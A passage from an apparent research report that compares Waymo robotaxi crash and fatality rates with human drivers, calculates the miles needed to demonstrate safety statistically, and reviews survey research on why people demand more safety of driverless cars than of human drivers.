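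The difference also affects Waymo's overall result, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in its human benchmark. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco, adjusted for unreported crashes in the same way, would lower Waymo's k there from 10 to 2.8 and its k for all five cities from 5.6 to about 3.4. Robotaxis would still be clearly safer than human drivers, but perhaps not five times as safe.

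Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's weak result in the IIHS study may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. That judgement is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked for signs that the police had been involved. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those they had rejected. Those crashes total about 180, close to the 159 they counted, so a different rule might not have changed the total much.

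The title of the Streetsblog article makes a different objection, that human driving is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that a car that crashes less often than human drivers is not necessarily "safe". A comparison with unimpaired drivers would be stricter, but Waymo says nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate properly. Waymo also says its own comparison measures the effect of replacing today's drivers and is not meant to decide how safe is safe enough.

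Robotaxis are also newer than most cars on the road, and new cars have better safety equipment. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested how much this matters by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference in injury claims.

Empty trips also lower the robotaxis' injury rate. In the IIHS crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no one inside. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, so Waymo's best reply is that its reduction in airbag crashes is 82%, the same as for injuries. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of the injury result.

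Weather and time of day are harder to adjust for. The cities in Waymo's comparison get almost no snow, and Waymo doesn't adjust for the hour because the human mileage data are annual averages. The lack of an hourly adjustment may make its cars look less safe than they are, because crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. But these percentages can't be converted into crash rates without mileage by time of day.

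The remaining objection is that the crash reports and mileage come from Waymo. Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues had the same difficulty, because companies had redacted part of nearly every report and some reports entirely. Waymo points out that the law requires it to report these crashes, that NHTSA can investigate gaps, and that anyone can download its data. But companies do not always comply fully. Cruise signed a consent order with NHTSA after failing to report all the details of a crash with a pedestrian. The IIHS study classified crashes and built its human benchmark independently, but it still had to use Waymo's mileage.

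### Deaths in crashes involving robotaxis

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in federal reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. (In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but it had a human safety driver.) Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars between then and August 2026, drawing on NHTSA's files and police accounts:

- In San Francisco on January 19, 2025, a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a fatal collision. Initial reports did not blame it.
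- In Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025, a motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right, and another car then struck the fallen rider.
- In Dallas on August 7, 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, according to the police's preliminary account.

Waymo cars were therefore involved in three fatal crashes, but no official record establishes whether any of the cars was at fault. The most detailed account of the Tempe crash is Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Waymo says in it that the car was signalling and giving way to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its left rear corner. NHTSA warns that companies' reports may be incomplete or unverified.

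The count may also rise. In November 2026, Phoenix police were investigating a crash involving two Waymo cars that left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. That is twice the national death rate, partly because a crash that kills one person often involves two or more drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have been in six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars drove to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in two, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened later.

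The estimate of k for involvement in fatal crashes is therefore 3, but the 95% range runs from about 0.8 to 25, so Waymo's cars may be no safer than human drivers by this measure. A hundredfold gain looks very unlikely, because a fleet that safe would have had only about 1 chance in 600 of being in two or more fatal crashes over this distance. But this measure includes fatal crashes that other drivers caused, and a robotaxi can't avoid all of those, however well it drives.

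### How many miles it would take

A robotaxi company with no deaths at all would still need to drive a very long way to prove its cars safer than people. Suppose that the cars' true death rate is r per mile and that each mile carries the same risk. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then:

chance of no deaths = e^(−r × n)

This chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

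At a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need 250 million death-free miles to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, and 25 billion to show that they are a hundred times as safe. These distances grow as human driving gets safer. They are 273 million and 27 billion miles at the official 2025 rate of 1.10, and 294 million and 29 billion at the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

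*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument well known. Using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show parity. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

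Each death raises the bar further. The table uses the 2025 death rate.

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the death rate | Miles to show k ≥ 1 | Miles to show k ≥ 5 | Miles to show k ≥ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 273 million | 1.4 billion | 27 billion |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 431 million | 2.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 572 million | 2.9 billion | 57 billion |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 705 million | 3.5 billion | 70 billion |

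By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but with two fatal crashes. The upper bound is therefore 6.3 fatal crashes in 271 million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million. That is well above the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and just above the rate of 2.2 at which human drivers in Waymo's cities are involved in fatal crashes. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

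Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused doesn't solve the problem. If there have been none, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles. If human drivers are at fault in half of the fatal crashes they are involved in, their at-fault rate is also 1.1, so zero deaths would only just show that Waymos are as safe as human drivers.

Waymo could show a hundredfold gain sooner for serious crashes than for deaths, because serious crashes are more common. It would need about 1.4 billion miles without one, which is one-twentieth of the distance needed for deaths. The result might not carry over to deaths, because a car can be better at preventing crashes that break bones than at preventing the rarest and most violent ones.

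### Software updates and new cities

The 3/n formula assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software and hardware. It drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. Driving 27 billion miles would take well over a century at that pace, or about seven years if its annual mileage doubled every year. By then the software would be very different from today's, and most of the evidence would come from versions no longer in use.

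Waymo combines all versions of its driving system in one analysis. It argues that splitting the data would leave too few miles in each group, and that researchers have long combined versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. This is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but if an update introduced a new fault, the combined crash rate would be slow to reflect it because it would include hundreds of millions of earlier miles.

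For new software, Waymo relies on tests before release and on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some of the evidence comes from simulation. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests can cover rare events without waiting for deaths on the road, but Waymo runs them itself, and they cover only the situations it chooses to simulate.

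Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate. Waymo's latest comparison leaves out most of the cities it now serves, including Denver. Because it snows there, the existing data offer little guidance on how the cars will do in winter.

### Which survey thresholds the record meets

In the surveys behind the "four to five times" figure, Chinese respondents wanted self-driving cars to cause about 2.4 times fewer injuries than they would accept from human drivers, and South Koreans wanted 4 times fewer. Waymo's k for injuries is above 2.4 in all five cities. Its overall k of 5.6 also meets the Korean threshold, but its k in Los Angeles and Phoenix does not, and without the correction for unreported human crashes the overall figure drops below the threshold, to about 3.8. For crashes that only damage property, the least important kind, respondents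 in both countries wanted a ratio of 3.5. Waymo probably falls short of that, since the IIHS figures give 2.7, with a 95% range of about 2 to 3.7.

No version of the injury data shows a gain close to a hundredfold. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which a fleet a hundred times as safe as human drivers would have had about 10.

Respondents wanted robotaxis to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, measured by deaths. It isn't yet clear from Waymo's record whether its cars meet that standard. On involvement in fatal crashes, the plausible range includes both 1, which would mean they are no safer than human drivers, and 5. Showing a fivefold gain over the national death rate would take 1.4 billion miles without a death, about five times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

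## Why ordinary road deaths are tolerated

About 100 people a day died on American roads in 2025, and few of those deaths caused any public protest. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Some would apply to any car, but others depend on there being a human driver, so the public may not tolerate deaths involving robotaxis in the same way.

### Starr's thousandfold estimate

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from accident records how much risk Americans accept. He argued that society finds an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial and error, so the death rate of a long-established technology should show what people will tolerate. By this reasoning, Americans have come to accept roughly 36,000 deaths a year in return for the benefits of driving.

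Starr plotted each activity's death rate against its estimated benefit per person, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. The voluntary curve was about a thousand times higher, so he concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose.

Starr's estimate does not hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reported that his involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr placed the natural hazards point arbitrarily because he had assigned these hazards no benefit. When Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted new curves to the remaining data, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so no single ratio separates them. The other points were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable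 method gave $100.

Starr's classification is also weak support for the claim that people tolerate road deaths because driving is voluntary, since he put motor vehicles on the involuntary curve. *Risk within Reason*, a critique of how society manages danger, counts cars among the voluntary risks. Neither label fits everyone. A commuter with no bus service has little choice about driving, and pedestrians can't opt out of the risk from other people's cars.

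Starr also noticed that Americans drove more as driving became safer, and suggested that the risk had levelled off where society found it acceptable. Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes had risen about fourfold while car travel rose about sevenfold, so driving may have increased because more people could afford a car. People who drive show that they prefer driving to the alternatives at the risk they believe they are taking, but they may still think that risk is too high.

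### What people say about the risk of driving

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Respondents in both studies said whether each activity or technology could acceptably be riskier, was acceptable as it was, or was too risky. If it was too risky, they said how many times safer it would have to be. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable when reducing it further would not be worth the cost.

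In 2013, respondents who rated the risks of each activity first wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer on average, while those who rated the benefits first wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. Only police work and skiing had higher averages. In HSE's terms, people therefore tolerate road deaths without accepting them. A robotaxi fleet with a k between 5 and 8 would bring road travel to about the level of risk these respondents called acceptable for ordinary cars.

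The exact multiples deserve little weight because the two averages come from groups of 33 and 42 people who often disagreed with one another. They also wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but were content with the risk from handguns, which they rated the most dangerous item on the list.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Respondents in both studies also rated each activity on nine characteristics, such as how new its risks are and whether it kills many people at once. Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues found that these ratings mostly reflect two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, which Slovic developed in later work. Dread is high for risks that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to be fatal. Unfamiliarity, which he called "unknown risk", is high for risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood.

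The table gives some of Fox-Glassman and Weber's results, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Motor vehicles | Railways | Airlines | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread (7 = most dreaded) | 2.56 | 2.47 | 4.49 | 5.28 |
| Deaths at once (7 = many) | 4.10 | 5.08 | 6.00 | 5.97 |
| Personal control (7 = most) | 4.41 | 3.52 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| Familiarity (7 = oldest risk) | 5.70 | 6.12 | 5.47 | 3.73 |
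| Involuntary (7 = fully) | 3.04 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 5.08 |
| Times safer it should be | 4.7–7.9 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–0.8 | 2.5–2.7 |

Driving and flying are about equally familiar, and respondents thought flying was slightly more voluntary than driving, so choice can't explain why people dread flying more. Driving and flying differ greatly in personal control and in how many people die at once.

People also know that driving is dangerous. They ranked motor vehicles sixth of the 30 items for risk, well above airlines, yet gave them a below-average score for dread. But dread did not determine how much safer they wanted each item to be. They dreaded airlines more than cars and still judged airlines safe enough, presumably because flying is already so safe. Slovic's dimensions explain which deaths alarm people better than they predict a required value of k.

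Robotaxis were not on the list, but they would probably score higher than ordinary cars on both dimensions and lower than nuclear power on dread. A passenger has as little control as on an aircraft, and the technology is new. Deaths come one or two at a time, as with other cars, though a software fault could affect a whole fleet at once. Robotaxis should seem less new as more people ride in them, but passengers will still lack control, and people can go on dreading a form of travel long after it has become familiar, as with flying.

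### How the deaths happen and who benefits

Road deaths are scattered across thousands of places, so they rarely become public events. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stuck at dark intersections. Nobody was hurt, but the local news covered it and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin (2026) points out in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that the people killed in ordinary crashes across the country that day did not make the news.

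The risk also looks negligible to each driver. At the 2025 rate, a ten-mile drive has about a 1 in 9 million chance of involving a death. If that year's death toll continued, an American's lifetime risk of dying in traffic would be about 1 in 120, but that risk is spread over a lifetime. In *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argued that motorists were reluctant to wear seat belts because they thought about one trip at a time, and the danger on any one trip was too small to worry them. Robotaxi passengers may come to think the same way after a few uneventful rides, but people who never ride won't have that reassurance.

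Most adults drive, so they share in the benefits and can imagine making the same mistakes as other drivers. This probably makes them more tolerant of road deaths, but the survey evidence is weak. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship. Their respondents rated nuclear power almost as beneficial as motor vehicles, yet dreaded it twice as much.

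People may also tolerate road deaths because they attribute each one to an individual's mistake. Once investigators find that a driver was speeding or a pedestrian stepped out, the crash seems to need no further explanation, and newspapers often report it as an isolated event. Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023), in *Motonormativity*, complain that people ask what injured cyclists and pedestrians were wearing instead of why they had to share space with heavy vehicles. This way of thinking works less well for robotaxis. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one car's mistake is evidence about the rest, whereas a drunk driver's crash is little evidence about other drivers.

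### A more lenient standard for cars

Walker, Tapp and Davis coined the word "motonormativity" for the habit of judging harm from cars more leniently than similar harm from other sources. To test for it, they wrote five statements about driving and changed a few words in each to make a matching statement about something else. The polling company YouGov randomly assigned 1,053 British adults to the driving versions and 1,104 to the other versions.

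The largest difference was over air pollution. While 75% agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes, only 17% agreed when the statement was about driving. On physical danger, 65% of men and 55% of women agreed that risk is a natural part of driving and that drivers must accept possible serious injury, compared with 38% of men and 25% of women when the statement was about working.

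Goddard (2024), in *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, repeated the survey with 403 Americans and found a similar pattern:

| Statement, in short | Agreed about cars or driving | Agreed about the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People shouldn't make others breathe their fumes | 20% | 94% (smoking) |
| Serious injury is a risk you have to accept | 75% | 34% (working) |
| Society must accept the consequences | 28% | 15% (drinking alcohol) |
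| If it's stolen from the street, it's the owner's fault | 2% | 36% (other belongings) |
| It's fine to bend a few rules for the business | 9% (delivery driver) | 6% (chef) |

The last row matters most for robotaxis. British respondents also treated the delivery driver and the chef alike, and few excused either. Walker and colleagues suggest that people excuse the kind of driving they do themselves but not driving by a distinct group of "others". If so, a company's robotaxis would get little of the leniency given to private motorists. But the finding rests on a single question about breaking rules for profit, and people might be more forgiving of a company whose car crashed while obeying the law.

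Self-interest doesn't fully explain the leniency, because British people who seldom or never drove answered most of the questions much as drivers did. They were stricter about fumes, but still only 31% objected to driving in crowded areas, compared with 18% of drivers. Adrian Davis, one of the researchers, said in *The blind spot that stops us seeing the dangers of motoring* (Swansea University, 2023) that people who have only known a world built around motorists tend to see it as normal or even proper.

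The matched statements are not perfectly equivalent. Unlike smoking, driving gets people to work, so someone could reasonably object more to smoke than to exhaust. The researchers also chose topics where they expected to find a difference.

*Why do cars get a free ride* (Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 2025) had more mixed results. In this later study, 2,035 people in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands rated both versions of five pairs of statements, three of them new. Respondents were again much more lenient about exhaust than smoke, and slightly more lenient about loud cars than loud music. They held drivers a little less responsible for harm than people operating dangerous machinery. But they were less likely to say that nothing can be done about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease, which counts against the idea that people tolerate road deaths because they think they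 are inevitable. They were also less willing to subsidise drivers than cyclists.

Answers to the five pairs were only weakly related, so they may not measure a single bias. Dutch respondents were less lenient towards cars overall than the British and Americans. The samples were not representative of each country, but the result fits the researchers' view that the leniency comes partly from a country's roads and customs. If so, the leniency could change.

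### Why people expect more of airlines and railways

Flying is far safer than driving over the same distance. According to the Manhattan Institute, Americans from 1982 to 1986 were 70 times as likely to die on a car trip as on a scheduled flight along the same route. In the newer figures that engineers have used to set targets for driverless cars, the road death rate is 47 times the airline rate. Railways are also much safer than cars for their passengers, and Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents were content with the safety of both.

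To compare cars with aircraft, researchers usually count passenger-miles, where one passenger-mile is one person carried one mile. If the average car carries 1.5 people, the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles is about 0.7 per 100 million passenger-miles. Suppose flying were equally deadly, each flight carried 150 people 1,000 miles, and every fatal crash killed everyone on board. About one flight in 140,000 would then crash fatally. U.S. airlines run more flights than that in a week, so they would average more than one fatal crash a week. No government would let them continue, even though the risk per passenger-mile would be the same as in a car.

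People expect airlines to be safer than drivers only partly because an air crash can kill many people at once. Airline passengers can't steer, slow down or judge whether the pilot is tired, so they hand over responsibility along with control. The airline chooses the crew, pays for maintenance and profits from the flight. A regulator can also demand much more of a few airlines than of more than 200 million licensed drivers. All these differences favor a higher standard for airlines, so comparing airlines with drivers can't show how much each one adds to the standard people expect.

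### Car or public transport?

The required k could vary by a factor of about 50 depending on what people compare robotaxis with. If they judge robotaxis as they judge ordinary cars in practice, a k slightly above 1 might be enough. If they expect robotaxis to be as safe as airliners, k would have to be roughly 50 to 70, not far from the hundredfold target.

For passengers, a robotaxi has a lot in common with public transport. A company owns the vehicle and sells the ride, and passengers can't take over in an emergency. But passengers have no control in human-driven taxis either, and they don't seem to expect those taxis to be as safe as airlines.

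Pedestrians have not chosen the risk from human-driven cars or from robotaxis. If a robotaxi replaces a human driver and is less likely to hit them, they are better off, but they may still object because a company is imposing the remaining risk and someone else is getting the ride. In later studies, Slovic and his colleagues found that an unequal split of risks and benefits is associated with greater dread. Pedestrians also bear an unequal share of the risk from ordinary cars, but they have grown up with those cars.

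Comparing self-driving and human-driven taxis helps show how much of the difference comes from losing control, because passengers have no control in either. Liu and colleagues surveyed 292 Chinese students and again found that they were less willing to accept the risk of a self-driving taxi than that of an equally safe human-driven one. The gap came mainly from lower trust in the self-driving car.

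## Why people ask more of a machine than of a human driver

Psychologists often give two reasons why people want a self-driving taxi to be safer than one with a driver. The first is the better-than-average effect. Most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver doesn't impress them. The second is algorithm aversion. People tend to prefer a human to an algorithm that performs equally well or better, as earlier research had found in predictions of students' performance and in medical diagnosis. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants, that tested for both effects with self-driving cars. The results support algorithm aversion, but cast doubt on the idea that people demand more safety because they overrate their own driving.

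### What people demand from a car and from a driver

In the first study, 1,745 Americans imagined riding with Uber or Lyft. Half were offered a self-driving car, and the rest were offered a human driver whose safety the company had calculated from driving data. Respondents used a slider to set the lowest safety level they would accept for the ride, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). They used a similar slider to estimate what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

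The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear, which implies a k of about 3. The slider didn't let people rate themselves as worse than average, but only 7% answered below 10%, so this limit can't explain such a high median.

Only 11% of survey respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Even fewer would accept a human driver at that level, so the 11% doesn't show that people hold machines to a special standard. It may mostly show that people name a high minimum when a survey asks for one, since many Americans take Uber and Lyft rides without knowing the driver's accident record. Respondents were clearly stricter with the self-driving car only at the 75% and 90% safety levels.

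The researchers then surveyed another 896 Americans, describing safety in percentiles. A car at the 75th percentile, for example, is safer than 75% of drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. At all but the lowest levels of safety, people were again less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver. At the bottom percentile, 19 people would ride in a self-driving car, while only one would ride with a human driver.

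The third study, an online experiment with 1,925 people, most clearly measures how much more people ask of a machine. On average, participants wanted a human driver to be at the 68th percentile for safety and a self-driving car at the 79th.

### Does overconfidence set the bar?

In both national surveys, people who rated themselves as safer drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer too. This self-rating predicted their demands better than age or gender did. But people answered both questions on similar sliders, so the link may partly reflect a tendency to drag any slider far to the right.

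The online experiment tested whether overconfidence causes the demand. Half of the participants first read about the better-than-average effect, with examples that included driving. On average, they rated their own driving at the 61st percentile, while the other participants rated theirs at the 73rd. They also demanded less from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. The published test statistics imply a drop of about 8 percentile points for human drivers and 2 for cars, which widened the gap between the two standards from about 8 points to 14.

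Making people doubt their own driving did not lower the level of safety they demanded of self-driving cars, which suggests that the demand doesn't come from thinking they drive very well. The percentile survey supports this, because the extra demand on machines came mainly from people with more modest opinions of their own driving. Respondents who rated themselves below the 75th percentile had about three times the odds of accepting a human driver at that level as of accepting a machine at that level. Those who rated themselves above it treated the two almost alike.

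Overconfidence may still have some effect. The experiment can't rule out a drop of up to about 5 points in the level of safety participants demanded of the cars, and some participants may have lowered their self-ratings to seem modest without changing their minds.

A low opinion of other drivers doesn't seem to make people much more accepting of AI drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* used a national survey to test whether Americans who worry about dangerous driving in their area think better of AI drivers. Those who worried were slightly more favorable to AI as a driver but less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

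Overconfidence in their own driving probably matters more when people consider buying a self-driving car than when they consider taking a robotaxi, which often replaces a stranger's driving instead of theirs. In *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others*, Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) surveyed 580 Americans and found that they wanted less automation in their own cars than in other people's. A repeat with 193 people gave the same result. The difference came from people's high opinion of their own driving, not from a belief that the technology would work worse for them.

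### Why these answers don't give a value of k

The percentage slider squeezes everything from a tenfold gain, at 90, to perfect safety, at 100, into the last tenth of the scale, so someone who wants a hundredfold gain, at 99, is only one point away from someone who wants no accidents at all. Averages are also misleading. If one person answers 50 and another 100, the average is 75, or k = 4, although the first would accept k = 2 and no value of k would satisfy the second.

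Percentiles don't convert into k, because a driver's rank doesn't show how many fewer crashes that driver has. The researchers switched to percentiles partly because they suspected many people had read the percentages as percentiles. But the percentile survey was also confusing, because its examples described safety as a lower lifetime risk of death, while respondents had to answer with a percentile on a scale whose top was labelled "Only if it were 100% safe". The 79th percentile therefore can't confirm or contradict the "four to five times" that Liu and his colleagues found.

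A survey's format also affects how much people seem to value extra safety. In *Changes in Traffic Jams and Injuries Impact on Acceptability of Automated Vehicles*, Egner (2024) asked people to rate driverless trucks that would change injuries and traffic jams by various percentages. Acceptance rose steeply with the first few percent, then levelled off. On the fitted curve, increasing the reduction in injuries from 90% to 99% adds only about 2% as much acceptance as increasing it from zero to 90%. In the Tianjin survey, which used death rates, those two steps would count about equally because each is a tenfold cut in risk. Egner recruited people through social media advertisements and discarded many careless answers, so the exact curve is uncertain.

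### Distrust and fear

Liu and colleagues tried to separate distrust from fear. They told students in China and South Korea to imagine riding in a taxi with the average safety of all human drivers. Some read that a person was driving, and others read that the car drove itself. The students answered on scales from 1 to 10.

| | China, human driver | China, self-driving | South Korea, human driver | South Korea, self-driving |
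|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.96 | 6.31 | 3.45 | 6.44 |
| Trust | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.19 | 5.14 |
| Acceptance of the risk | 5.44 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 4.01 |
| Willingness to ride | not asked | not asked | 6.12 | 4.64 |

Students found the risk of the self-driving taxi less acceptable. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this gap was statistically linked to trust and to fear. Lower trust accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in China and about 40% in South Korea. Fear had no reliable effect in either country, although it differed far more than trust did.

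The Korean students, however, rated their willingness to ride about 1.5 points lower for the self-driving taxi. Fear accounted for about 1.2 points of the difference and lower trust for about 0.4. (These add up to slightly more than 1.5 because there was a small remainder in the opposite direction.) A person may therefore think robotaxis are safe enough to allow on the roads but still be too frightened to get into one. The researchers' later test of a taxi five times as safe showed the same split.

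The analysis can't prove that distrust causes people to reject the risk, because the researchers measured trust without trying to change it. They also asked students whether they trusted the car's driving after the students had just read that it was as safe as the average person's. A low score may mean only that a student didn't believe this.

### How much more a death counts

For *Death by automation* (2020), Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus asked 412 people in The Hague and Delft to choose between transport policies as citizens instead of passengers. The 2018 survey was set in 2045, when half of all traffic would be driverless. For each policy, it gave the number of deaths from human-driven cars, from technical failures in driverless cars and from hacking, and the reduction in travel times. People's choices showed how many deaths of one kind they would trade for another.

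In an earlier Dutch study of this type, a death caused by a software fault counted about four times as much as one caused by a human-driven car, and a death caused by hacking counted 5.5 times as much. If a death counts four times as much, driverless cars must be four times as safe (a k of 4) for their deaths to weigh no more than those from human driving. Huang and colleagues also found that deaths caused by driverless cars counted for more, but concluded that the cars did not have to be "orders of magnitude" safer.

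They also found that part of the extra weight came from there being almost no such deaths at the time. To test this, they showed one group the actual figures and another group forecasts in which driverless cars were already killing people every year. An extra death stands out less against a higher number, so the extra weight should shrink as deaths become more common. The experiment may understate this effect, because only a quarter of the forecast group said they had taken the forecast into account, compared with just over half of the group shown the actual figures.

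### Betrayal by a safety device

People react especially badly when something meant to protect them hurts them instead. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied this reaction, called betrayal aversion, in 2003. *Moral heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two equally expensive cars. In a serious accident, drivers of Car A had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of Car B had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill them.

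More than two-thirds chose Car A, although its risk was 2% and the other car's was 1.01%. When other participants chose between the same two risks with no mention of a deadly air bag, they preferred the lower one, so the numbers themselves had not confused people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the air bag meant to protect them was enough to make most people reject a car that was nearly twice as safe.

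Shariff and colleagues think that promises of safety could make people react more harshly to robotaxi crashes. They cite an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. By the same logic, a fatal crash may anger people more if the company advertised its cars as protection from bad drivers than if it advertised a convenient ride.

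Some of the industry's promises were also poorly founded. Advocates often said that self-driving cars would prevent up to 94% of road deaths, because human error was the immediate cause of that share. This assumes that the cars would avoid all those crashes and cause no new kinds. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017) advised companies to prepare the public for accidents and to describe their cars as improving, not perfect. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes was measured, so it is easier to defend than those promises, but advertising it could still lead people to expect too much.

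Betrayal aversion may be weaker for robotaxis than for air bags, because a robotaxi is mainly a means of transport and many of its crashes look like ordinary ones. Koehler and Gershoff found in *Safety First?* that the aversion weakened when people saw the risks in visual form, when they chose on behalf of someone else, or when the harm came from a failure to act. If this carries over to robotaxis, regulators choosing for the public may feel less of this aversion than passengers do. People might also be less angry at a car that failed to brake than at one that swerved into someone.

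### A bias or a reasonable allowance?

Sunstein thinks choosing Car A is a mistake. He considers punishing betrayal a good rule for dealing with babysitters and security guards, but thinks people should choose a safety device if it lowers their overall risk. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) reply in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* that an air bag that kills drivers does harm beyond the deaths, because it damages trust in manufacturers and safety agencies. They accept that avoiding betrayal regardless of the consequences would be unreasonable.

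The same disagreement applies to robotaxis. Someone who fully believed that a robotaxi was as safe as a human driver, and cared only about staying alive, would have no reason to prefer the human. But people may sensibly doubt a safety claim. Suppose a company claims a safety factor of k, and a passenger thinks there is a probability p that the claim is wrong and the cars are really r times as dangerous as human drivers. The passenger's expected risk, relative to riding with a human driver, is:

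expected relative risk = (1 − p) ÷ k + p × r

If a company claims its robotaxis are five times as safe as human drivers, but a passenger sees a 10% chance that they are five times as dangerous, averaging the two risks makes them only about 1.5 times as safe. Raising the claim to 100 times as safe raises that figure only to about 2. If better evidence cuts the doubt from 10% to 1%, the original claim yields a figure of about 4. A doubtful passenger can therefore reasonably ask for a large safety margin, but a company will gain more by proving a modest claim than by making a bigger one.

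How much doubt is reasonable depends on the company and the kind of harm. Waymo's record leaves little doubt that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so uncertainty no longer justifies demanding that Waymo be several times safer on that measure. Uncertainty still justifies caution about deaths, and about companies that don't publish their mileage.

New kinds of failure justify some extra caution too. Past crash rates don't account for a fleet-wide software fault or hack that hasn't happened yet. Even if the average risk were the same, a city would have reason to prefer a hundred crashes spread over a year to a hundred in one afternoon, which would overwhelm its hospitals.

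Loss of control is a weaker reason for taxi passengers to ask more of a machine, since they aren't driving in either case. But they can ask a human driver to slow down, and some people dislike trusting a machine with their lives. Robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) mentioned this discomfort and wondered who would be accountable after an accident. They also liked the cars' cautious driving and the lower risk of conflict with a driver.

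Fear is a good enough reason for someone to avoid a robotaxi ride they wouldn't enjoy, but it is a weaker reason to keep robotaxis away from everyone else, because fear doesn't make the cars more dangerous.

If people ask more of a machine mostly to allow for uncertainty, they should ask less as they see more evidence. That is hard to test because only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). When YouGov asked 1,002 American adults in August 2025 which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal, 78% chose one with a human driver and 9% chose a driverless one.

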